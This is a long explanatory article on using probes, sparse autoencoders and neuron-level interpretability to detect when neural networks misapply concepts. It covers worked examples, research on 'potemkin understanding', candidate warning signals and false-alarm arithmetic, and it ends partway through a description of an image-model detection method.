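# Using concept-finding interpretability methods to detect unreliable use of concepts in neural networks

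## How concepts are found inside a neural network

Interpretability research studies what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Much of it concerns concepts, which are categories or properties that a network may represent and use, such as "striped", "watermelon" or "true statement". These concepts form during training rather than being programmed in, so researchers have to look for them afterwards, mostly with two tools. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recognise one concept they have chosen. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that breaks up the internal state of the network under study into thousands or millions of parts, without researchers having to name a concept in advance.

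Both tools score how strongly a concept registers on a given input. A network can apply a concept unreliably, for example by treating a striped green beach ball as a watermelon, or by recognising watermelons in English sentences but missing them in French ones. If such mistakes affect the concept's score, the tools could also help detect them. This is hard to test because the tool can be wrong as well as the network. When an input does involve a watermelon, a low watermelon score may mean that the network missed it, or that the network recognised it and the probe failed to pick that up.

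### Activations and directions

A neural network is made of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations. A language model computes one such list per layer for every token (a word or a piece of one), and each list is typically a few thousand numbers long. The list can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

Most concept-finding methods rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activation space. The further the activations lie along the watermelon direction, the more strongly the network represents watermelon. If a sentence is about a watermelon and also in the past tense, the two directions add up. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, state the assumption formally: for each value z of a concept there is a linear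 transformation T such that z = Th, where h stands for the activations at some layer. A weighted sum of the activations is therefore enough to recover the concept. They tested this in two small language models, using sentences they generated from a grammar and labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. A linear probe for each value was accurate on its own concept and no better than chance on the others. This is decent support for the hypothesis, although four clear-cut concepts in generated sentences are a very easy test.

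In a note in their online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability researchers consider it less important that each concept fits into a single dimension than that representations are linear. Most methods can adapt with little change if some concepts take up several dimensions, but if representations turn out not to be linear at all, "it's back to the drawing board".

### Probes and concept activation vectors

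Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers because probes can take readings at many points in a network without affecting what it does. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, a probe on the raw input picked the wrong category 99% of the time. The error fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% at the last block, so a probe's accuracy depends a good deal on which layer it reads.

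Suppose a researcher wants a watermelon probe for a language model. The researcher collects a few hundred sentences, some about watermelons and some not, and labels them 1 and 0. The model processes each sentence while the researcher records its activations at one layer. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, who trained probes on 113 yes-or-no datasets, used the activations at the last token, so that everything relevant in the text came before the point of measurement. The last step is logistic regression, which searches for weights w and an offset b such that

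score = σ(w·h + b), with σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)),

comes out close to 1 on the sentences labelled 1 and close to 0 on the rest. Only w and b change during this training. The language model stays as it was.

In a toy example with invented numbers, the model has two activations, and the trained probe has weights 2 and −1 and an offset of −1. The sentence "She cut the watermelon into wedges" produces activations of 2.0 and 0.5. The weighted sum plus the offset is 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 − 1 = 2.5, which σ turns into a concept score of 0.92. "He bit into the red flesh and spat out the black seeds" describes a watermelon without using the word. It produces activations of 1.0 and 0.6, for a score of 0.60. "They bought a pink and green sofa" produces 0.9 and 1.4, for a score of 0.35.

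A threshold of 0.5 sorts all three correctly. At 0.7, the seeds sentence becomes a miss, which is a low score where the concept is present. At 0.3, the sofa becomes a misfire, which is a high score where the concept is absent. The language model's computation is the same at all three thresholds, so these errors come from the probe.

A probe can also be accurate for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. Alain and Bengio warn that a probe given too many activations may fit even random labels, which would make its readings meaningless. They also probed a digit-recognition network before any training and found that its random early layers reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. An accurate probe therefore shows that information about a concept is available at a layer, but not that the network has learned the concept or applies it well.

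For images, the best-known relative of the probe is the concept activation vector. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) run photos of striped things and random photos through an image classifier, then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept activation vector is at right angles to the boundary between the sets and points towards "more striped". It corresponds to w in the watermelon probe. Some of their experiments used only about 30 photos from a search engine.

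Kim and colleagues also wanted to know how much a concept matters to the classifier's output, so they took the derivative of the score for a class, say "zebra", along the concept vector. The derivative is positive if moving the activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. They summarised the influence of stripes on the class as the share of zebra photos with a positive derivative.

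The procedure returns a vector for any set of photos, even a random one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photos, and discard concepts whose influence is not consistent across runs. This filter removes meaningless vectors but is less effective against vectors that represent something slightly different from their name. When Kim and colleagues used a "CEO" vector to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because the vector also represented suits and ties.

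### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, which needs labelled examples of a concept that somebody has already thought of, an SAE needs only a large supply of activations. SAEs are based on the idea that a network may represent far more concepts than it has activations at any one layer, but that only a few of them are relevant to any one token. An SAE therefore converts each list of activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero.

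Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form. For activations x, the encoder computes the long list z, and the decoder uses z to build an approximation x̂ of the original:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, while the W's and b's are the quantities that training adjusts. Each entry of z is a feature. The decoder assigns every feature a direction in activation space and adds up the directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. Training minimises

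‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the sizes of all entries in z, multiplied by a constant λ, so each feature the SAE uses adds to the loss. This penalty keeps z sparse. If the loss had no reconstruction term, the SAE could minimize it by switching every feature off.

The penalty also pushes every positive value towards zero, including the values of features that should be strongly active. To avoid this, Gao and colleagues used a variant called TopK, in which the encoder keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. The training loss is then just the reconstruction error. They used this method to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations.

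TopK also makes a feature's value depend on how strongly other features activate. Suppose we run an SAE with k = 2 on the three sentences. In the wedges sentence, the watermelon feature is strongest and a feature for cutting is second, so TopK keeps both. In the seeds sentence, features for eating and for seeds are both stronger than the watermelon feature, so TopK sets the watermelon feature to zero.

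| Sentence | Watermelon present | Probe score | SAE feature before TopK | SAE feature after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She cut the watermelon into wedges | yes | 0.92 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| He bit into the red flesh and spat out the black seeds | yes | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0 |
| They bought a pink and green sofa | no | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0 |

The probe and the feature now give different results for the seeds sentence, although they use the same activations. The same mechanism operates in real SAEs, but the effect is milder because they keep more than two features per token.

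Features are numbered during training but not named. To label one, a person or a language model looks at the passages that activate it most and guesses what they have in common. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual automated check, in which a language model writes the description and the experimenters test whether it predicts the feature's activity on passages that model has not seen. Kantamneni and colleagues applied automatic labelling to features that separated sentences containing the phrase "living room" from sentences without it. One of the eight strongest features was labelled "mentions of living rooms", while the label for another concerned materials for scientific experiments.

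Labels tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" did well on an earlier automated score, which rewarded a label for covering the cases where the feature was active but did little to penalize it for covering others. Anyone who monitors the feature using this label will record a miss at every ordinary "stop", even though the network and the SAE may both be working well and only the label is wrong.

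*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction objectives also cannot reliably separate two concepts that always occur together in the training activations, unless further assumptions are made. For example, if watermelons and picnics always appeared together, an SAE could reconstruct the activations without a separate feature for watermelons.

### Measuring how well a score separates cases

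Since any threshold is a choice, researchers mostly report measures that don't require them to choose one. The most common is AUROC (also called AUC), the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Another measure, FPR95, sets the threshold to accept 95% of the good cases and reports the share of bad cases that are also accepted, so lower is better.

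Add five sentences to the three above, so that four contain a watermelon and four do not, and compare the original probe with a retrained one:

| Probe | Scores with watermelon | Scores without | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.70, 0.35, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.875 | 25% |
| Retrained | 0.92, 0.80, 0.75, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.35, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.875 | 50% |

There are 16 ways to pair a watermelon sentence with one of the others. The original probe ranks 14 of these pairs correctly. It fails only where the other sentence, perhaps one about cantaloupes, scores 0.70 and the watermelon sentence scores 0.60 or 0.40. The retrained probe also ranks 14 pairs correctly, so both probes have an AUROC of 0.875. For FPR95, a probe must accept at least 95% of the watermelon sentences, which here means all four. The original probe can do that with a threshold of 0.40, which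 also accepts one of the four other sentences. The retrained probe gives one watermelon sentence a lower score, so its threshold has to drop to 0.30, which accepts two of the others.

Which inputs count as good cases depends on the task. When the task is to predict whether the model's output is wrong (failure prediction), the good cases are the inputs that the model gets right. When the task is to detect unfamiliar inputs, the good cases are the familiar ones.

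An input is in-distribution if it resembles the data used to train the model or the tool, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. For a probe trained on English recipes, more English recipes are in-distribution and French ones are OOD. Kantamneni and colleagues built OOD tests by changing the language of the text in some datasets and replacing historical figures with cartoon characters in others.

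AUROC can hide problems here. Suppose the switch to French halves every score of the original watermelon probe. The ranking does not change, so AUROC stays at 0.875. FPR95 also stays at 25% if we reset the threshold using French data. But a deployed probe would keep its English threshold of 0.5 and miss all four watermelons.

### Features or neurons

Probe directions and SAE features both combine many activations. An older approach reads single neurons, the individual units of a network. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) explained that many researchers had moved away from this approach because many neurons respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses each neuron to represent several concepts. Researchers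 hoped SAEs would separate these concepts.

However, an SAE can learn different features each time it is trained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature to its closest partner in the other SAE and counted it as shared if the two features' directions agreed closely in both the encoder and the decoder. For the language model Llama 3 8B, 30% of features were shared. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and even across nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features had sensible labels. TopK SAEs varied more than older SAEs that use a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of SAE features is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and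 that we should not treat it as the true list of concepts the network uses.

Training SAEs on more data makes their features more stable. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In one setup, the share of strictly matching features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was often close to the reference with much less data, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well from a rather different set of features. Ghosh and colleagues also cite a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that the unstable features carry little of the signal, which makes the instability less worrying. Still, a watermelon feature may appear in one run and not the next, so its absence is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

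Meanwhile, the case against neurons has weakened. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped build the original case for superposition and now thinks the field misread its standard examples. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of these halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function and another 7% or so have two related functions. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what one counts as "one thing".

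Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a compatible result by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron's output is the same for both. The automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

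*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports the most detailed numbers. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations studied in a Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions of the neurons were enough to tell passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Catching a misapplied concept usually requires a much harder distinction, such as telling watermelons from cantaloupes rather than from random text.

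Even if individual neurons are readable, there may be too many to inspect. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Between the smallest and the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The two camps may also partly be talking about different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little packing in the neurons but a good deal in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Many probes and SAEs take their readings from the residual stream.

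The dispute matters most to people searching for concepts that nobody has named yet. For concepts with labelled examples, plain probes have performed well compared with both SAE features and neurons. Mueller and colleagues found that probes tracked known concepts substantially better than SAE features did, unless two concepts almost always appeared together in the training data. They also found that the SAEs generally spread one concept over about ten features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested how well neurons chosen by a Claude agent or a simple similarity search could detect harmful text. The chosen neurons generally did better than keyword search and similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

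## Why finding a concept does not show that it is applied well

Suppose an image model labels a striped green beach ball "watermelon". A watermelon probe gives the photo a score of 0.92, the same score it gives a photo of a real watermelon. The probe is working correctly, because its score reflects what the network represents as a watermelon, and that includes the ball. A more faithful probe would not help, because it would reproduce the network's mistakes more faithfully. Detecting the error requires another signal that differs between the two photos.

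Probes are a partial exception because they usually learn from labels for what is actually in the input. A probe can therefore pick up information that the network carries but never uses, and it is sometimes right where the network's answer is wrong. This works only if the information survives to the layer being probed. If the early layers produce nearly the same activations for balls and fruit, no probe on a later layer can distinguish them.

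Calling the network's response to the ball a mistake requires a standard for what its concept should represent. The network might have a concept of round, green, striped things and have applied it correctly. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss an answer from philosophy. On this view, training selects an internal state because it does a certain job, and that job is the state's function. If its function is to represent watermelons, the state is in error when it activates for a ball. A simpler, practical standard is whether the label "watermelon" picks out watermelons, since that is what people who rely on the label want.

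### Defining a concept and using it

A language model can have a concept and still fail to apply it, and this can be seen in ordinary conversation. GPT-4o correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, then tried to write in that scheme but produced lines that did not rhyme, and then seemed to recognise that they did not. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, fake villages that were supposedly all façade.

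They argue that exams designed for people are valid for language models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways that people do. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and write f* for the correct one. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on S agrees with it everywhere. Keystones exist because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, somebody who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake. A language model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f* on all of S but departs from it elsewhere.

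To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as the keystone. They asked seven models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. Where a model's definition was correct, it then had to use the concept in three ways:

| Task | Example | Share of answers wrong |
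|---|---|---|
| Classify | Is this pair of words a slant rhyme? | about 28% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Generate | Construct a game in which a given player has a strictly dominant strategy | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a section missing | 40% |

The 0.55 that Mancoridis and colleagues report for classification is twice the error rate, scaled so that 1 corresponds to guessing. The models differed a good deal; when generating examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the time and Qwen2-VL failed 62% of the time.

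The claim about people is the weak point. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that nobody who understood the concept would make these errors, but they did not measure how people do on the same tasks, and plenty of students can recite a definition that they cannot apply. They did check whether a stricter keystone would help, by also requiring several correct classifications before crediting a model with the concept. Performance on further questions improved only modestly, which suggests that the problem goes beyond a poor choice of keystone.

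They also tested whether the models were at least consistently wrong. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time. But o3-mini was much less consistent on another test, in which a model wrote new questions about something it had just answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. Its grades differed from the expected ones about a third of the time.

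Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea, but all their evidence comes from the models' outputs. When GPT-4o wrote its failed poem, the network could have failed to detect the missing rhyme, or it could have detected the problem and produced the word anyway. Distinguishing these possibilities requires examining the network's internal activity.

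### Newer models

All seven models are now old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a repeat on current models, a Google benchmark that tests whether models get simple things right every time, without first asking them for definitions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answers every question six times.

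Requiring several correct answers can lower a model's score well below its accuracy on a single try. If a model gets a question right in five of six tries, its single-try accuracy is 83%. But only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of those tries contain no error, so its chance of four correct answers is 33%. The strictest measure requires four correct answers on each of the four variants, or 16 in all. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the lowest score among all 18 models was 18.6%.

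These questions are not a fair sample of simple tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model from an earlier group had got wrong. Individual human raters got 90.8% of the original questions right, less than the best models on a single try. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 answers right about 61% of the time (0.97 to the power of 16). The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster on particular questions, which makes them easier to predict.

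*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) finds that smaller models can also know a concept without using it well. Models read short stories and were asked what a character knows and what the character will do next. For example, a character who does not know that the milk is sour will probably pour it. Llama-3.1-8B recognised the mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so the model systematically favoured the wrong answer. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63.2%, which suggests that much of the problem lay in using the concept. Worked examples raised that accuracy to 66.0% but lowered accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%, so a model's use of a concept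 can improve in one task and get worse in another.

In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), a study of simulated markets, GPT-4.1-mini described the correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases but carried it out in one of 135. GPT-5-mini did better, and in one condition it acted correctly as often as it described the correct action. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sums up the wider literature by calling models' understanding in use "real but uneven".

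### Many mechanisms for one task

Beckmann and Queloz propose an explanation for the unevenness based on what researchers have found inside networks. They distinguish three levels of understanding. At the conceptual level, a network has one internal representation that connects the many appearances of a thing. Their main example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge whether the input is the bridge's name, a description in another language or a photo.

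The next level is understanding the state of the world, which consists of connections between concepts, including connections that change. Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, keeps an internal record of which squares each player holds. When researchers altered that record, the model proposed moves that were legal on the altered board.

The highest level is principled understanding, where a network replaces memorised cases with a compact procedure. One small model learned addition that wraps around at 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. It first memorised its training examples. Much later in training, it began to treat numbers as angles on a circle and add them by rotating, which also gave correct answers for sums it had never seen.

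Probes and SAE features mostly provide evidence of the conceptual level. To show that a feature stands for the bridge, researchers check that it responds to many kinds of references to the bridge (sensitivity) and that only the bridge triggers its strongest responses (specificity). They can also amplify the feature and see whether the output changes. A feature that passes all these tests could still play little part in a particular answer, because networks seldom rely on a single mechanism.

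When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while another responds to the name and promotes basketball. To add 36 and 59, the same model combines a rough estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the last digits. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, with little central control. Some are general procedures, while others are memorised fragments or shortcuts that happen to work on most inputs, and several bad mechanisms can outweigh a good one.

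Some evidence for this goes beyond single examples. Merullo and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Queloz describe, removed the parts of models' weights that matter only for a few inputs. The models became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept their ability to reason logically. So at least some of the simpler mechanisms can be separated from the rest. But we cannot tell from a correct answer to a given input which mechanisms produced it.

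### Five ways to go wrong

The previous section used "misfire" and "miss" for errors by a probe. The same words serve for a network's own errors, provided that the tool reads the network faithfully. Together with three other failures, they look like this for an image model:

| Failure | Photo | Watermelon score | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfire | A striped green beach ball | high | "watermelon" (wrong) |
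| Miss | A yellow-fleshed watermelon | low | "pineapple" (wrong) |
| Blurring | Pink cubes in a fruit salad | middling, and so is papaya | could be either |
| Unsupported answer | A picnic with something round under a cloth | low | "watermelon" (perhaps right) |
| Ignored score | A watermelon painted as a football | high | "football" (wrong) |

When a concept misfires, the other concepts active alongside it should show signs of the error. The ball's high watermelon score comes without the usual signs of food, and perhaps with signs of sand and plastic. Anthropic researchers caused an extreme misfire by forcing Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the bridge. Someone who looked only at that feature would have concluded that the conversation was about the bridge, although the question had nothing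 to do with it. Misfires also occur without such intervention, for instance when a language model treats an unfamiliar name as one it knows.

Misses are harder to notice because most photos contain no watermelon, so a low score is normal. The best clue is a low score when features that usually accompany the concept, such as seeds, rind and slices, are present. Another is a score that jumps after a change that should not affect it, for example when a language model's watermelon score is low for a French sentence that mentions the fruit but high for the English translation.

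With blurring, the network has partly lost the distinction between two concepts. The activations for the pink cubes lie between those for typical watermelons and those for typical papayas, so neither score is high and a slight change in lighting could change the answer. If the network never learned the distinction, there may be no such sign in the activations, because every papaya would get a high watermelon score.

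An answer is unsupported when the network reaches it, rightly or wrongly, without using the concept. Othello-GPT seems to do this late in the game, when it relies less on its record of the board. The researchers who noticed this suspected that simple rules of thumb take less computation once few squares remain. The answers may be correct, but they count as unreliable here because they no longer depend on the position. An unsupported answer shows up as a confident output with a weak concept score. Researchers can confirm that the concept was not supporting the answer by altering the concept's activations and checking that the answer stays the same.

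Researchers found a circuit in language models that processes the logical form of syllogisms correctly, yet the models still judged arguments partly by how plausible they sounded. If all apples are "vegetations" and all vegetations are institutions, it follows that some apples are institutions, but the models were less likely to accept this argument than an equally valid one about apples and fruit. Beckmann and Queloz describe the correct circuit as drowned out by mechanisms that respond to content. A probe on that circuit would show the right verdict even when the model gave the wrong answer.

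Errors in the probe can look like unreliable use of a concept by the model. If the probe gives a low score when the model correctly answers "watermelon", the model may not have guessed; the probe may have missed the concept. Changing the activations along the probe's direction does not fully settle this, because an unchanged answer could mean either that the model guessed or that the probe's direction is wrong.

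### Five signals that might give a warning

The possible warning sign that is easiest to check is the strength of the probe's score. In the earlier example, the probe gave 0.92 to the sentence about watermelon wedges and 0.60 to the one about red flesh and black seeds, so a monitor would treat the second reading as more doubtful. This could reveal blurring and some misses, but it cannot reveal the error when a beach ball scores 0.92.

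For the ball, a monitor could look at the typicality of the whole feature pattern. Researchers record the network's activations on many inputs where it applied the concept correctly, and then measure how far a new input lies from them. A standard measure is

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

where h is the new list of activations, μ is the average over the correct uses, and Σ describes how those uses vary. Dividing by the variation means that a departure counts for more in a direction where correct uses hardly differ. Suppose a feature for food averages 2.0 on real watermelons, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the ball gets 0.1. The ball is then 3.8 standard deviations below normal on that feature, although its watermelon score is perfectly ordinary.

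The natural way to detect unsupported answers and ignored scores is to have a monitor compare the concept score with what the model says or does and flag any conflict. The monitor misses the error in the beach ball example because the score and the answer are both wrong but agree with each other.

To test whether a score is stable under small changes, the monitor rephrases the sentence, crops the photo or adds a little noise to the activations, then measures how much the score varies. Readings of 0.92, 0.90 and 0.91 are more reassuring than 0.92, 0.40 and 0.75. The changes must not alter the correct answer, but rewording text can easily do so. A stable score can also be wrong, since the network may mistake the ball for a watermelon from every angle.

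The last candidate is a separate probe trained to predict error. Unlike the other probes' training labels, its labels record whether the model was right or wrong, regardless of the concept involved. In principle it could learn to use any of the traces above, as well as traces nobody has thought of. But it needs a large collection of known mistakes, and it will learn whatever distinguishes them from the correct answers. If most of the recorded mistakes involve French text, the probe may learn to detect French instead of error.

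### Whether a monitor needs to look inside

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that internal findings are enough to show that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Their argument applies to concepts too. A successful probe shows that activations predict a label, but many concepts can fit the same labels. For example, in a typical set of true and false sentences, experts widely believe nearly all the true ones, so a probe trained on that set could be tracking either truth or expert belief. Friedman and Duede note that an early probe for truth worked on affirmative statements but failed on negated ones.

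Friedman and Duede think one can rule out such alternatives only by observing what the model does in many different contexts. They draw a parallel with neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense objects through an electric field, which they adjust when another fish interferes with it. Scientists first studied this response with signals that covered the whole fish. They realised that prey produce narrow, local signals only after watching fish catch prey, and experiments with narrow signals then revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier work had missed. Friedman and Duede also point to warning signs that can be checked without access to the network. Earlier work that Duede co-wrote found that language models' made-up answers read more like stories than their accurate ones, so an unusually story-like answer deserves extra scrutiny.

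The best reply is that behavioural evidence has a similar limitation, since good behaviour in one context need not carry over to another. Friedman and Duede accept this. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, argue that two agents can have identical track records but be organised differently inside, in ways that matter in new kinds of cases. With people, we get around this by asking for an explanation or posing a hypothetical. Mancoridis and colleagues' results suggest that an explanation is a much poorer guide to what a language model will do, which makes internal evidence more valuable for models than it would be for people.

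Even so, Friedman and Duede seem right about what has to be shown first. A distance such as d² is not evidence about reliability until someone has shown that it tends to be larger when the model is wrong, including in contexts that weren't used to set it up. They do not reject internal methods, only the claim that these matter most. Most of the relevant experiments check an internal measurement against the model's errors anyway.

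### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

That check is easy to get wrong because models can handle unusual inputs correctly and fail on ordinary ones. Othello-GPT's training data left out every game that began with a particular opening move, about a quarter of the game tree, yet the model still predicted legal moves in those games. A detector of unfamiliar inputs should flag them, but every flag would be a false warning of error. The question about coffee mugs, by contrast, looks ordinary, and several models get it wrong.

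Models usually make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, so detecting those inputs (OOD detection) is related to predicting wrong answers (failure prediction). But a method can excel at one task and be poor at the other. Suppose a model handles 1,000 inputs, 100 of them unfamiliar, and makes 30 mistakes on the unfamiliar inputs and 70 on the rest. A perfect OOD detector flags exactly the 100 unfamiliar inputs and has an AUROC of 1. When used to predict failure, the same detector catches only 30 of the 100 mistakes, and 70 of its 100 flags are false alarms. Its AUROC for that task is 0.61, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

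Of the five signals, typicality is the most likely to flag an unusual input even when the model applies the concept correctly, because it measures unusualness directly. Comparing the input with correct uses of one concept, instead of with all the training data, reduces this problem but does not remove it. For example, a watermelon carved into the shape of a swan is an atypical watermelon, but the model may still recognise it easily.

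### How many warnings would be right

Even a detector that really does predict errors can produce mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose a model applies a concept 1,000 times and is wrong in 100 of them. A detector catches 80% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 10% of the correct uses. It flags 80 errors and 90 correct uses, so 80 of its 170 flags, or 47%, are right. The same detector looks worse on a more accurate model:

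| Errors per 1,000 uses | Errors caught | False alarms | Total flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 170 | 47% |
| 30 | 24 | 97 | 121 | 20% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 107 | 7% |

AUROC does not show the effect of the error rate, because it compares errors with correct uses regardless of how many there are of each. The top models make roughly 30 errors per 1,000 single tries in *Humanity's First Exam*, for which Kelly and colleagues chose questions because models get them wrong. The rate for simple concepts is probably lower on everyday inputs.

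Whether 47% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. In the first row, 830 uses go unflagged and 20 of them are wrong, an error rate of 2.4% instead of 10%. If a person or a second model can check each flag with little effort, that is a large gain for 170 checks. If every flag blocks an answer, the system withholds 90 correct answers to stop 80 wrong ones. In the last row, getting half the flags right while still catching eight of the ten errors would require cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.8%.

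## Tests on image models with known errors and unfamiliar inputs

Image classifiers are a convenient place to try out these signals, because researchers already have the right answer for every photo and can add inputs that are likely to cause mistakes. Most of the experiments use ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories, and a vision transformer or a ResNet-50 that learned to sort photos into those categories. The detectors see a mixture of ordinary ImageNet photos and troublesome ones. What a good score means depends on how researchers chose the troublesome ones:

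| Troublesome images | Is the model's label wrong? | What a correct flag shows |
|---|---|---|
| Things outside the model's categories (semantic shift) | Always | The image is unusual and the label is wrong |
| Blurred, noisy or redrawn versions of familiar things (covariate shift) | Sometimes | The image is unusual |
| Any images that the model labelled incorrectly | Always | The label is wrong |

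Semantic shift guarantees an error because the model must pick one of its categories, so a model with no "beach ball" category must label a beach ball as something else. But every such image is also unusual, so these tests cannot distinguish a detector of misapplied labels from a detector of unusual images. Covariate shift, such as blur, could distinguish them because a model still labels many blurred photos correctly. However, the usual scoring counts a flag on a blurred photo as correct whether the model's label is right or wrong.

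### Comparing an image with the average for its class

SAID, a method from Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measures how typical an image's features are of the class that the model assigned to it. They train one SAE at each of four layers of the classifier, run the training photos through, and store the average feature values for every class at every layer. When the classifier assigns a new image x to class ĉ, SAID computes at each layer l

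s_l(x) = (z_l · μ_ĉ,l) / (‖z_l‖ ‖μ_ĉ,l‖),

where z_l holds the image's feature values and μ_ĉ,l the average values for class ĉ. This is the cosine similarity. It is 1 if the image activates the same features as the class average in the same proportions, and 0 if the two have no active features in common. The final score is the plain average of s_l over the layers, and SAID flags the image if that falls below a threshold.

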